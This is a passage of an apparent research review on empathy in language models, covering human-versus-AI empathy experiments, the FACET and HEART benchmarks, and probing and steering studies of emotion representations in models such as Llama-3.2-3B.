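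Festor and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence that labelling a text as AI-written lowers its ratings, because the first experiment found no significant effect of the label. A small penalty still seems more likely than none, because both human and AI texts in that experiment scored lower under the AI label than under the human label on all four questions. The label was also easy to miss, since 288 of the 931 people who started couldn't recall their instructions correctly, and the researchers excluded them.

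In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' third experiment, accurate labels cut GPT-4's lead over the crisis responders among onlookers from 0.83 points to 0.38. Labels may matter more to recipients. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficulty of their own and receive a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The chatbot's replies generally did better, but Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that recipients felt equally heard by both when the labels were accurate.

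### Rating AI higher and choosing people

Unlike those experiments, which assigned people a reply, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose whether it came from a human or an AI. In the first three of its four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. They did this 16 or 20 times. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. They later received up to two replies, at most one from each source.

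| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Choices of a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Five undergraduate assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Five undergraduate assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected online workers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online workers, each writing to one participant | 58.4% | 0.26 |

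The last column shows how much the comparison group matters. Each undergraduate had to write 40 replies, two for each of 20 imaginary sufferers, so the later replies were probably less heartfelt than the first. When Wenger and colleagues switched to the replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead shrank by more than three quarters. The situations and the AI's replies also changed, so the better human writing may not explain the whole difference.

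The preference for people is moderate. A quarter of the participants in the first study chose AI most of the time. Participants may also have tried both decks out of curiosity over their 20 draws, which would pull the average towards 50%. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the same preference in other work, even where people had to wait for a human reply.

Wenger and colleagues consider several reasons why participants chose people. One is that if empathy takes a person effort, receiving it shows that you matter to them. Participants felt more cared for by replies that seemed effortful, and the link was generally stronger for human replies. But they thought the AI had put in more effort, so perceived effort can't by itself explain that choice. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or judged the effort from the finished text. Wenger and colleagues also suggest that the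 preference may be part of a wider aversion to algorithms, since people avoid AI advice on dating and moral dilemmas too. And when the human replies were of high quality, participants didn't reliably rate the AI's higher for authenticity or for how connected they felt to the responder.

A relationship with the responder may matter more than any of this, but every human responder in these studies was a stranger. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that people might accept clumsier empathy from a friend who knows them well.

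The two findings that Wenger and colleagues call a paradox are compatible, because participants chose before they saw the reply, and most of the rating questions were about the reply or how it made them feel. The user whose grandmother died might find the model's paragraph better worded and still want another person to know about the death. The ratings also leave out anyone who never chose AI. In the fourth study, only 119 people rated a reply from each source, and all of them had been willing to ask AI for empathy at least once. That may be why AI replies kept their lead there under accurate labels but lost it among Yin and colleagues' recipients, who could not choose the source.

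### Length and the standard reply

Length can't fully explain why models' replies are rated as more empathetic than people's, although models often write more and a long reply can seem more caring. Gueorguieva and colleagues hired freelancers with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts. The freelancers' replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, but scored 3.71 for empathy, compared with 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1's replies averaged only 147 words and scored 4.14. *SENSE-7* (2025), which covers 695 conversations that the users themselves rated, found no significant effect of the length of the AI's replies on empathy ratings.

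Gueorguieva and colleagues think that models have learned a formula that people like. They divided the content of replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation, advice, questions and personal stories. People marked the tactics in 593 replies, and the researchers searched for a sequence that fitted as many model replies as possible. In the resulting template, the reply may open by expressing sympathy. It restates the user's situation and validates the feeling, in either order and any number of times, and then moves on to advice, facts and more restating. After that it can alternate between reassurance and advice.

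One example is a model's reply to a user whose rage at a video game has led to self-harm. The reply expresses sympathy, restates the user's rage and frustration, and calls it understandable to feel passionate about something enjoyable. It then gives six numbered strategies, from time limits to professional help, and ends by reassuring the user that it's okay to take a step back.

The template fitted 83% to 90% of each model's replies but 40% of the freelancers'. Gueorguieva and colleagues then tried it on replies to 1,000 other posts, using a model to mark the tactics. The template fitted 60% to 83% of the replies from three newer models and 6% of the human ones. Where it fitted a model's reply, it covered 81% to 92% of the text on average.

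This second test is fairer to the models, because the researchers had built the template from the first set of replies. The 6% should be read cautiously, because the human replies this time were popular Reddit comments, and 68% of them included something from the commenter's own life, which the template has no place for. Only 17% of the freelancers told such a story, and none of the models in the first study did. The models also gave advice less consistently in the second test, with the lowest rate for any model at 55% of its replies. Restating appeared in at least 95% of every model's replies in both tests.

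It is less certain that the template causes the high ratings. The freelancers restated and advised in about nine out of ten replies and still scored lower, so the order or wording of these moves may matter more than their presence. In Lee and colleagues' second study, model replies containing "sorry" or "really sorry" tended to score higher, but this is only a correlation.

A reply can also fit the template whether its statements are true or false. Replies 1 and 2 to the flu shot message both fit, but only Reply 1 corrects the false belief. Restating a message is also weak evidence that a model recognised the emotion in it, since a model can repeat that the user can't stop crying without identifying the guilt.

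High ratings in these experiments therefore show only that models from 2025 or earlier, when asked for empathy, could write a single reply that readers liked better than the replies of most human strangers the researchers recruited. Raters who see only a post can't check whether the poster's account is accurate, so they would have trouble penalising a reply that wrongly accepts it.

### One reply and a whole conversation

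Single-reply tests also can't show whether a model repeats itself over a conversation. Raters see only one reply from each source to a given post, so they don't see how a formula that seems attentive once can become tiresome. A user who writes ten messages about the same bereavement might get ten restatements and ten assurances that the grief is understandable. Lee and colleagues point out that in a longer exchange, a model must also remember what the user has said and keep track of how their feelings change.

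The conversations in *SENSE-7* averaged ten turns, and those with a poor turn got significantly lower overall empathy ratings. Averaging ratings of separate replies would obscure this, because one bad reply among nine good ones lowers the average only slightly. Users' scores on seven aspects of empathy were so similar that the researchers combined them into one score. That score correlated with whether users called the interaction positive (0.66) and whether they had succeeded at their task (0.62), so it may partly measure how well the conversation went in general.

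The single-reply format also works against questions. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, no model asked a question in more than 11% of its replies. That matters little when nobody will answer. In a conversation, asking the grieving user what they keep thinking about when they remember the drive could bring out the guilt that the first message only implied, and the next reply could respond to it. A rater who sees only one reply can give credit for the question but can't judge how the model would respond to the answer.

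## Models tested on both recognition and production

Most of the studies so far tested either recognition or production, each with its own models and messages. To learn whether models that do well at one also do well at the other, researchers have to give both tasks to the same models. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this. FACET, by Lv and colleagues, tests models on naming feelings and writing replies. *HEART* tests them on judging replies and writing them.

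### What FACET tests

FACET (the Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test) has 480 items, each in Chinese and English. Psychologists and psychotherapists designed templates and rewrote a first batch of machine-written items. Claude Sonnet 4 then generated over 800 candidates from that batch, and the experts filtered and revised them. Lv and colleagues tested nine models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped to draft the items.

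Of the 480 items, 300 have a fixed answer. They are split equally among five tasks, and in three of these the model has to choose a feeling from the list of 62 emotions. The first task states the feeling openly, the second conceals it, and the third requires the model to predict it from the situation alone. One such item describes an 18-year-old who walks in on her brother's classmates laughing at a home video of her at ten, performing a "princess show" in a bedsheet. The expected answer is shame or embarrassment.

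The other two tasks don't test recognition as this report defines it. In one, the model rates the seriousness of a suicide risk on a five-level scale. In the other, it chooses the best response to an awkward social situation, and the answer key is open to dispute. In one item, a best man has seen the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party, and the bride asks him whether he noticed anything. According to the key, he should advise her to postpone the wedding if her doubts persist. Suggesting that she ask the groom directly is marked wrong, though many sensible people would choose it.

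The models' average accuracy across the five tasks ranged from 40% to 57% in English and from 47% to 64% in Chinese. Every model scored lower on concealed feelings than on open ones. On concealed feelings, no model scored above 38% in English or 58% in Chinese.

Translation may explain part of the difference between the languages. In the item about the deleted chats, the wife's last line in English is "do you want me to avoid it?", which is unnatural English. Lv and colleagues checked the versions by translating them back, but a sentence can pass that check and still sound unnatural. Exact matching also lowers the scores by counting close answers as wrong. In the item where a junior employee answers vague criticism with "So do you have any specific suggestions?", most models chose grievance, which is close to the expected answer of aversion or dissatisfaction.

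### Who judged the dialogues

The remaining items are messages that the model has to answer. FACET rates the replies on five qualities:

- *emotion matching*, or whether the tone suits the user's state;
- *empathetic understanding*;
- *emotion deepening*, or helping the user explore the feeling;
- *emotion regulation*, or offering a useful way to cope or a new way to see the situation;
- *expression naturalness*.

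The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the nine models tested. It compared anonymous replies in pairs, in both orders, and graded how much better each winning reply was. Lv and colleagues converted the results into ratings with an Elo-related system that gives larger wins more weight.

They had first tested several models as judges on 75 questions that three experts had also judged. GPT-5 agreed with the experts slightly more than Gemini did overall (a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.64), but on naturalness its kappa was only 0.43, compared with Gemini's 0.57. They chose Gemini because its agreement varied less across the five qualities. Gemini ranked third in Chinese and seventh in English, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own replies.

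The judge's instructions probably mattered more than which model did the judging. They required Gemini to mark down stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel", structured phrasing, and replies with more than three suggestions. They also reduced a winning reply's margin by one level if it was 300 to 480 English words long, and let a longer reply win only if it was much better than its rival.

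Lv and colleagues report that models which relied on stock phrases got lower ratings, and infer that users find such phrases inauthentic. However, the ratings came from a model instructed to penalise stock phrases, not from users, so the correlation partly reflects that instruction. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, readers rated formulaic model replies higher than human replies.

### GPT-5 and the anniversary dinner

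GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both languages, but its replies ranked eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked sixth for accuracy in English and first for its replies. When Gemini compared the two models' English replies, GPT-5 won 1.4% of the comparisons that weren't draws.

Lv and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message from the Chinese set. A woman took the day off for her wedding anniversary and prepared a candlelit dinner. Her husband came home at ten without a gift, and she forced herself to smile through the meal. A week earlier, he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday.

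The reply from ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 included a question about whether smiling through dinner had felt like having something stuck in her chest. It also highlighted the detail that made the evening hurt: "He can remember a colleague's occasion, yet somehow forgot your most important day." GPT-5's reply briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of optional solutions.

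Doubao's reply shows the woman more clearly that someone has followed her story. But it also includes a claim she hadn't made, that her husband forgot the anniversary. He may have forgotten, or he may have been held up at work and embarrassed about the gift. The reply therefore goes beyond validation and supports a conclusion about her husband, who isn't there to respond.

FACET's instructions include sample replies that take different approaches to the same complaint, from a woman who is upset because her boyfriend was worrying about a female classmate on her birthday. The model answer for empathetic understanding tells her that any woman would feel uncomfortable. The one for emotion regulation asks if there might have been other circumstances and suggests she recall how he usually treats her. FACET scores the two separately, though a good friend might say both.

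GPT-5's English replies came last for matching the user's tone and for naturalness, but second for emotion regulation, behind Kimi K2. A user who wanted to know what to do next might have ranked the models differently.

### A rank correlation from nine models

GPT-5 and Kimi K2 are striking examples, but two models can't establish a pattern. A rank correlation uses all nine. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and no ties,

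ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. These are FACET's English results:

| Model | Accuracy (rank) | Dialogue rating (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.44% (1) | 1,040.6 (7) | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 53.78% (2) | 949.2 (8) | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.39% (3) | 1,078.7 (6) | 9 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.67% (4) | 1,079.6 (5) | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 47.06% (5) | 1,089.2 (4) | 1 |
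| Kimi K2 | 46.89% (6) | 1,262.9 (1) | 25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.00% (7) | 1,164.1 (2) | 25 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.67% (8) | 1,149.8 (3) | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.78% (9) | 891.4 (9) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 158, so ρ = 1 − 948/720, or about −0.32. The same calculation for Chinese gives −0.30. Leaving out the suicide-risk and social-situation tasks, so that only those on open and concealed feelings remain, gives similar figures of −0.35 and −0.30.

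Nine models are too few to establish that models better at naming feelings write worse replies, although the results lean slightly that way. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur by chance about two times in five. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The English result is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship (about −0.8) to a moderate positive one (about 0.45).

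The English correlation also depends on one model. Without Qwen3, which came last on both measures, it would be −0.88, but that looks strong only because we chose which model to drop after seeing the scores. In Chinese, dropping Qwen3 moves the correlation only from −0.30 to −0.40. The Chinese results aren't an independent check, since they come from the same nine models and translated versions of the same items.

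FACET also tested models on judging replies, the other kind of recognition, which allows a rougher comparison with production. Six of those models also had their own dialogues rated. Across the six, the rank correlation between agreement with the experts and the dialogue rating is −0.09 in English and −0.03 in Chinese. GPT-5, the best judge of the six overall, wrote some of the lowest-rated replies. With only six models, this comparison is even weaker evidence than the one with nine.

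### A gap between models or within one

Lv and colleagues conclude that recognising a feeling doesn't reliably lead to a good reply. But the lack of correlation across the nine models doesn't show that any particular model recognises a feeling and then fails to use it. If all nine read most messages well enough to answer them, differences in their ratings would depend on other things, such as length and tone. The correlation could then be zero even though every good reply relied on recognising the feeling.

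The paper calculates a gap for each model by subtracting its standardised accuracy from its standardised dialogue rating. In Chinese, GPT-5's gap is −3.11, which the paper calls "cognitive-dominant", and Kimi K2's is +2.00, which it calls "interactive-dominant". But a standardised score only measures how far a model is above or below the average of the nine, so the nine gaps in each language add up to zero. Even if every model wrote superb replies, some would still have negative gaps and count as cognitive-dominant. The raw scores can't be compared directly either, because 63% accuracy and a dialogue rating of 825 have no common scale.

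Researchers would have to use the same messages for both tasks to find a gap between recognition and production within one model. They could ask GPT-5 to name what the wife felt at the anniversary dinner, ask it separately to reply to her, and repeat this over hundreds of messages. If its replies were just as poor when it had named the feeling correctly as when it hadn't, failures of recognition wouldn't explain the poor replies. FACET uses different items for recognition and dialogue, so its scores don't allow this comparison.

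### HEART's three hundred conversations

Hippocratic AI, which develops voice agents for healthcare, led HEART with researchers from Stanford, UC San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin. They took 280 dialogues from ESConv, a set of English conversations in which one crowdworker describes a difficulty and another with brief training offers support. They cut each dialogue at a point where the person seeking support had revealed distress or asked for help. They used a language model to rewrite another 20 so that the support seeker became hostile.

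People and models then wrote the supporter's next message. Each dialogue received three replies from a pool of twelve people, some of them clinicians, and one from each of 16 models. All replies had to be one to three sentences long. The models were also instructed to acknowledge feelings, while the instructions for people emphasised a natural, speech-like tone.

Raters compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them. They were asked to choose the message that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way, and were given no rubric. *HEART* reports 15 raters in the text but eight in a diagram.

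When raters compared a model's reply with a person's, they preferred the model's in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%; the rest were ties. Excluding ties, models won about 57%. This modest lead is an average across strong and weak models. On the leaderboard, the best human replies ranked below eight of the models and above the other eight. The original ESConv supporters' messages ranked last.

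The models' advantage over people may also depend on how cooperative the user is. On the 20 hostile dialogues, the leading models only matched people. The models tended to repeat reassurance, while people more often acknowledged the tension or set a boundary. Twenty dialogues are too few for a firm conclusion, but the question matters because support chatbots will encounter angry users.

### LLM judges and generic warmth

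HEART also tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges, using a rubric of five qualities. Across 1,125 comparisons, the models agreed with people 78.7% of the time, while people agreed with one another 79.5% of the time. This fits the evidence from Kumar and colleagues that a model with a good rubric can come close to human experts.

Agreement between the model judges and people fell to 61.3% in ambiguous comparisons, where the five raters had no clear consensus and the judges' verdicts were mixed. This drop doesn't show that the models judge hard cases worse than an individual person does, because when five raters split three to two, a rater picked at random sides with the majority only 60% of the time.

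More worryingly, when the judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour warm replies that would fit almost any conversation, such as *HEART*'s example, "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." Unlike random mistakes, a consistent preference for such replies would not cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Using several judges may not remove it, because these judges agreed with one another (85.9%) more often than with people.

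One quality in HEART's rubric, *task-following*, limits warmth. It means respecting safety limits and the supporter's role, and the example of a bad reply urges someone to get a vaccine and dismisses their doctor's possible objections. But the rubric penalises overstepping rather than factual errors, so a reply that didn't correct the grieving user's mistake about the flu shot could still score well.

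### Why GPT-5 leads HEART and trails in FACET

GPT-5 came first in HEART with a rating of 1,612, followed by Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, with 1,604. The company's role is a reason for caution because researchers could choose dialogues, instructions and qualities that suit a model built for similar conversations, even though blinding stops raters from favouring a name. The eight-point lead is also close to a tie, as GPT-5 would be expected to win 51% of comparisons between the two.

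*HEART* is also unclear about whose preferences the ratings represent, attributing them to the human comparisons in one passage and to the LLM judges' scores in another. The judges didn't rate replies from their own model family, so GPT-5's rating at least doesn't include scores from GPT models.

Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in both benchmarks too, and Kimi K2 beats Gemini in both. GPT-5 is the one that moves, from below both of them in FACET to above both in HEART. The two tests differ in several ways that could explain this:

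| | FACET | HEART |
|---|---|---|
| What the model answers | Mostly a single message | A conversation of several turns |
| Language | Chinese and English | English |
| Length | The judge penalises replies over 300 words | The model must write one to three sentences |
| Who compares the replies | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a detailed rubric | People without a rubric, and LLM judges with one |
| GPT-5's place | Eighth in English, ninth in Chinese | First of 16 |

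Language can't be the main reason, because GPT-5 also did badly on FACET's English items. HEART's three-sentence limit seems the most likely explanation. In FACET, GPT-5 typically validated the feeling briefly and then gave a structured list of solutions. Such a list wouldn't fit into three sentences, and HEART's instructions asked for the validation that GPT-5 had kept short. Giving FACET's models the same limit would be an easy way to test this.

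The judges' criteria probably contributed as well. HEART's rubric gives credit for a concrete next step, whereas FACET's puts most of its weight on tone and understanding. GPT-5's strengths and weaknesses were partly the same on both benchmarks. Its lowest HEART score was for sounding like a thoughtful person, and its lowest FACET score in both languages was for naturalness. Its highest HEART scores were for following the details of the conversation and staying within its role.

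HEART also suggests that FACET's sample may have covered too narrow a range of ability. Across 15 of HEART's models, the HEART rating had a correlation of 0.70 with a general index of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The index doesn't test whether a model can name feelings, but the correlation suggests that weak models usually write weaker support. FACET's nine models were all among the strongest of their time, and a relationship that holds over a wide range of ability can disappear within a narrow one. Even in HEART, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same index score but HEART ratings 116 points apart.

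### Did preference-based training cause the gap?

Lv and colleagues suggest that preference-based training is the cause. They think it may reward the standard wording of empathy over an understanding of the particular person, and so produce safe, formulaic replies. This is plausible, but their study didn't test it, because they compared finished models from different companies, which differ in size, training data, instructions and much else. A test would compare the same model before and after preference-based training, or compare copies of it trained on different preferences.

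Lv and colleagues suggest that Kimi K2 may have acquired its superior empathetic expression during fine-tuning. If later training made GPT-5's replies worse and Kimi K2's better, explaining the difference would require knowing what each company rewarded, and FACET contains no information about that.

GPT-5 ranked first in HEART when asked for three sentences that acknowledge feelings. This is further evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that training destroyed its ability to write good supportive replies. Training may still have given it a habit of answering distress with a list of solutions. Such a habit would matter a great deal to users, most of whom don't add instructions about length, but it would be easier to correct than a missing ability.

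### Do people recognise more empathy than they express?

People may also be better at recognising empathetic replies than at writing them. HEART's raters chose models' replies more often than people's, so people as a group recognised better replies than they had written. But the raters only had to choose between two finished replies, which is easier than composing one.

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) tested whether personalised feedback from an LLM coach would improve what people wrote when supporting someone in difficulty. In this randomised experiment, 968 participants used a platform called Lend an Ear to support a language model that played the person in difficulty. They had 2,904 conversations, an average of three each, with about 11 turns per conversation.

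According to the abstract of *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, a brief coaching session brought participants' messages significantly closer to the patterns that the researchers treat as good empathic communication. So people can express more empathy than they usually do, and a little advice brings some of it out.

That doesn't yet show a gap between recognition and production, because the coaching may have either reminded participants of things they would have recognised in someone else's message or taught them what to look for. The second explanation is plausible because the crowdworkers' judgements differed so much from the experts' in Kumar and colleagues' study. Some participants may also have felt concern without putting it into words, which would be a gap between feeling and expression. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to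 have the same people judge and write replies, both before and after coaching.

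## What happens to emotional information inside a model

FACET and HEART record what goes into a model and what comes out, so they can't show whether a poor reply began with a misread feeling. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can also record every number it calculates in between. Bollepally and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

### Hidden states and linear probes

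A language model turns each token of a message into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the final list to predict the next token. The list at any stage is called the token's *hidden state*. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 28 layers, so each token has 29 hidden states (the starting list and the output of each layer), each with 3,072 numbers. In the message about the grandmother, the hidden state for "drove" depends only on the word itself at the start, but a few layers later it can also reflect the death that the user has just mentioned.

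A *linear probe* tests whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information, such as the writer's emotion. For each emotion e, the probe multiplies the numbers in the hidden state h by a set of weights and adds up the results:

score(e) = we · h + be

The probe then picks the emotion with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights (we) and the constant (be) to labelled examples without changing the model, then count the probe's correct answers on examples they held back. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the emotion itself, whereas a weighted sum can succeed only if the hidden states already separate the emotions fairly clearly.

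Bollepally and colleagues took 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions from EmpatheticDialogues. They averaged the model's hidden states over each description and trained a probe at each of the 29 stages to predict the emotion. The probe for layer 11 did best in cross-validation. It classified 63.6% of the 800 held-out descriptions correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

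A fairer comparison is with a classifier that only counts the words in the description, giving rarer words more weight. It scored 54.6%, because a single word can identify the emotion, as "scared" does in "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion". A probe on the starting lists, before any layer had processed them, scored 54.5%. The layers therefore added about nine points to the score possible from the words alone.

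Near-synonyms among the labels lower the score. When a probe had to choose only between "afraid" and "terrified", it was right 60.3% of the time, slightly less often than the word counter. It distinguished "lonely" from "furious" 98.8% of the time. A description like "A tornado came through my area last week" doesn't show whether its writer was afraid or terrified, so a better model might not be much better at telling the two apart.

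The model doesn't seem to store emotional information in one place. Probe accuracy was similar from about layer 8 to layer 17, and a second probe that did not use 63.4% of its possible inputs still scored 60.9%.

### Attention to emotional words

As a model writes each token of a reply, it divides its attention among earlier tokens in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 100%. Bollepally and colleagues recorded these weights while the model answered 200 opening messages, 20 for each emotion. On average, the user's message received only 5.8% of the attention, compared with 44.7% for the instructions and formatting, 34.8% for a marker that opens every text, and 14.7% for the reply so far. Within the message, emotion-related tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the others. This emphasis was strongest in layers 10 to 15, around where the probes worked best.

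The researchers selected emotion-related tokens automatically, taking those whose hidden state at layer 11 was similar enough to a direction they had calculated for the message's labelled emotion. These may simply be the informative tokens, such as "grandmother" and "died" rather than "my" and "on", and a model might attend more to informative words on any subject. The researchers also prompted the model to rate how emotional the user's situation was, from 1 to 5, which gave it a reason to attend to emotional words that it wouldn't have in an ordinary conversation. The 1.89 is therefore weak evidence that emotion in particular attracts attention.

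### Emotion directions and drift

To follow an emotion from message to reply, Bollepally and colleagues defined a direction for it among the hidden states at layer 11:

de = μe − μ

Here μe is the average hidden state of the 400 descriptions labelled with emotion e, and μ is the average of all 4,000. We subtract μ because the ten emotion averages are otherwise almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Subtracting it removes what all short English accounts of personal situations have in common and leaves what distinguishes each emotion.

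Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Drift is the similarity of the message to the emotion's direction minus the similarity of the reply:

drift = cos(hmessage, de) − cos(hreply, de)

If an angry message has a similarity of 0.30 to the anger direction and the reply has 0.10, the drift is 0.20. A negative drift means the reply is closer to the emotion's direction than the message was.

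The average similarity was 0.239 for messages and 0.125 for replies, and drift was positive in 77% of the 200 pairs. Drift was largest for "furious" (0.269) and "angry" (0.229), close to zero for "hopeful" (0.017) and negative for "grateful" (−0.070). Bollepally and colleagues also compared each text with all ten directions, and the closest was the labelled emotion's for 50.5% of messages and 36.5% of replies.

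### Does drift mean that the model lost the feeling?

A model that recognises fury at layer 11 may not have lost track of it when it answers in a different tone, because a good listener doesn't answer fury with fury. If the grieving user received the reply "I can't stop crying either", drift would be low, but the user would be worse off than with a calm and kind reply. A reply that asked for the vaccine's batch number would also move away from sadness, so drift can't distinguish a calm, kind reply from a cold one. Bollepally and colleagues suggest that the shift may be appropriate, or that training may have given the model a general preference for positive or neutral language, and they say their data can't separate the two explanations.

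To calculate drift, the researchers got the reply's hidden state by feeding the finished reply back into the model as a separate text, without the message it answered. Drift therefore uses the model to compare the emotional tone of two texts, and doesn't follow the model's own processing either. A model could keep the user's fury in its hidden states throughout, use it to choose soothing words, and still show a large drift.

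The researchers recorded the hidden states of the reply's tokens as the model wrote them, and report that these states generally became less similar to the user's emotion towards the end of a reply. The appendix has a placeholder where the figures for this should be.

The labels are also a problem because they describe the whole situation behind a conversation, while the model received only the opening message. "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday" is labelled "furious", and "My car broke down on my way to work yesterday" is labelled "grateful". Presumably something infuriating happened to the cake, and someone stopped to help with the car. When a message doesn't yet express gratitude, even a mildly pleasant reply can be closer to the gratitude direction than the message is, which would produce the negative drift.

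Replies might also lean towards gratitude and hope whatever the user feels, since polite assistants tend to write that way. Replies to "grateful" and "hopeful" messages make up a fifth of the total but, by my count from the published percentages, 32 of the 73 replies that were closest to the labelled emotion's direction. None of the 20 replies to "devastated" messages was closest to the devastation direction. Counting how many replies to furious messages were closest to gratitude would show whether the model carries positive feelings over from the user's message or adds them regardless of what the user feels.

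The prompt cast the model as a medical assistant and asked for one or two sentences, which may have encouraged a neutral tone. Nobody rated the replies, so the study doesn't show whether high-drift replies were better or worse. It used one small model and 20 replies per emotion, so the order of the emotions in the middle of the ranking could easily change in a repeat. The probe result is more reliable, but it shows only that the information was available at layer 11, and the model may not have used it.

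### Changing a direction and watching the reply

A causal test requires an intervention. In *activation steering*, researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α weakens it. If the replies change as expected, and adding random directions doesn't have the same effect, then the direction influences what the model writes.

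Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, steered the same Llama model. They had GPT-4o-mini write 480 descriptions of everyday events without emotion words, then prompted Llama to respond to each event with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. To separate the emotion's effect from the event's, they subtracted the average of the six versions from each one. They added the resulting directions to layers 11 to 20 while the model responded to new events, with no instruction about emotion. The model expressed the intended emotion in 91.22% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o-mini with manual checks. Asking for the emotion in the prompt worked in 98.96% of cases.

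They also switched off the individual units, or neurons, that contributed most to each direction. Removing two to four per layer had most of the effect on the direction's strength in the hidden states, and removing up to 128 added little. This is limited evidence of a compact mechanism for emotion, because they had chosen the neurons for their contribution to the direction. The steering result is better evidence because it concerns the text.

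Wang and colleagues changed the emotion that the model expresses, whereas Bollepally and colleagues' probe detects the user's emotion. Making a model sound angry at an angry person isn't empathy. Researchers could test whether the model uses its representation of the user's emotion by weakening the fury direction in its hidden states as it processes a furious message, then having people judge whether the reply suits the writer less well.

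### Steering one part of empathy

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to empathy by steering the three components of EPITOME separately. For each component, they took 100 human replies that expressed it and 100 that didn't, and subtracted the second group's average hidden state from the first's. They added the resulting directions at layer 15 of three models with seven or eight billion parameters while the models answered 200 posts from people seeking support. A classifier trained on EPITOME's human ratings scored the replies from 0 to 2.

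With α = 1, the intended component rose in all three models. Others often moved too, as these changes in the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B show:

| Direction added | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | +0.100 | 0.000 | +0.115 |
| Interpretations | −0.105 | +0.160 | +0.090 |
| Explorations | −0.015 | −0.020 | +0.120 |

Steering Qwen towards emotional reactions raised its score for explorations, or questions, slightly more than its score for emotional reactions. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards explorations raised the exploration score by 0.57 and lowered the emotional reaction score by 0.225. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so overlap between them doesn't explain the drop. Ha and colleagues suggest that the added questions displaced expressions of concern. They also warn that a higher exploration score may reflect more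 questions without any deeper interest in the user's situation.

The measured size of the effects depends on the scorer. On the same rubric, Mistral-7B's unsteered replies averaged 0.24 for interpretations with the classifier and 1.75 with GPT-5-mini. Doubling the steering strength to α = 2 raised the classifier's score by 1.36 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.15. GPT-5-mini's scores had little room to rise, but two scorers with such different results for the same unsteered replies can't both be measuring interpretations well. No people rated the steered replies.

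The three directions also don't capture much of what changes a model's empathy. Telling Llama-3.1-8B "You are a cynical person" lowered its emotional reactions by 0.55. Across ten such personas, an average of only about 3% of the squared change in hidden states lay along any combination of the three directions.

### Is detecting a direction easier than steering with it?

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) compared detection and steering in the same models. Here "empathy" means willingness to abandon a task to help someone, for example to stop collecting coins in a game to protect a person being harassed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text prioritised people and the other prioritised the task. Cadile calculated a direction from 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15.

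Detection was almost perfect in all three models. The best layer in each had an AUROC between 0.996 and 1.00, so a randomly chosen empathic text would almost always score higher than a non-empathic one. Steering worked less well in two of the models, succeeding 65.3% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 61.7% in Phi-3-mini. Dolphin, a version of Llama without safety training, reached 94.4% when Cadile added empathy, but it produced empty replies or repeated "move" over and over when Cadile subtracted it.

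The detection test was very easy, though, because the writers of its 30 texts had opposite instructions about what to prioritise. Cadile also found that the Phi-3 direction seemed to reflect a lack of focus on the task more than the presence of empathy. Such a direction could sort the test texts perfectly and still work poorly for making a model kinder. AUROC and steering success are also on different scales, so the AUROC of 1.00 and the steering success rate of 65.3% can't be directly compared.

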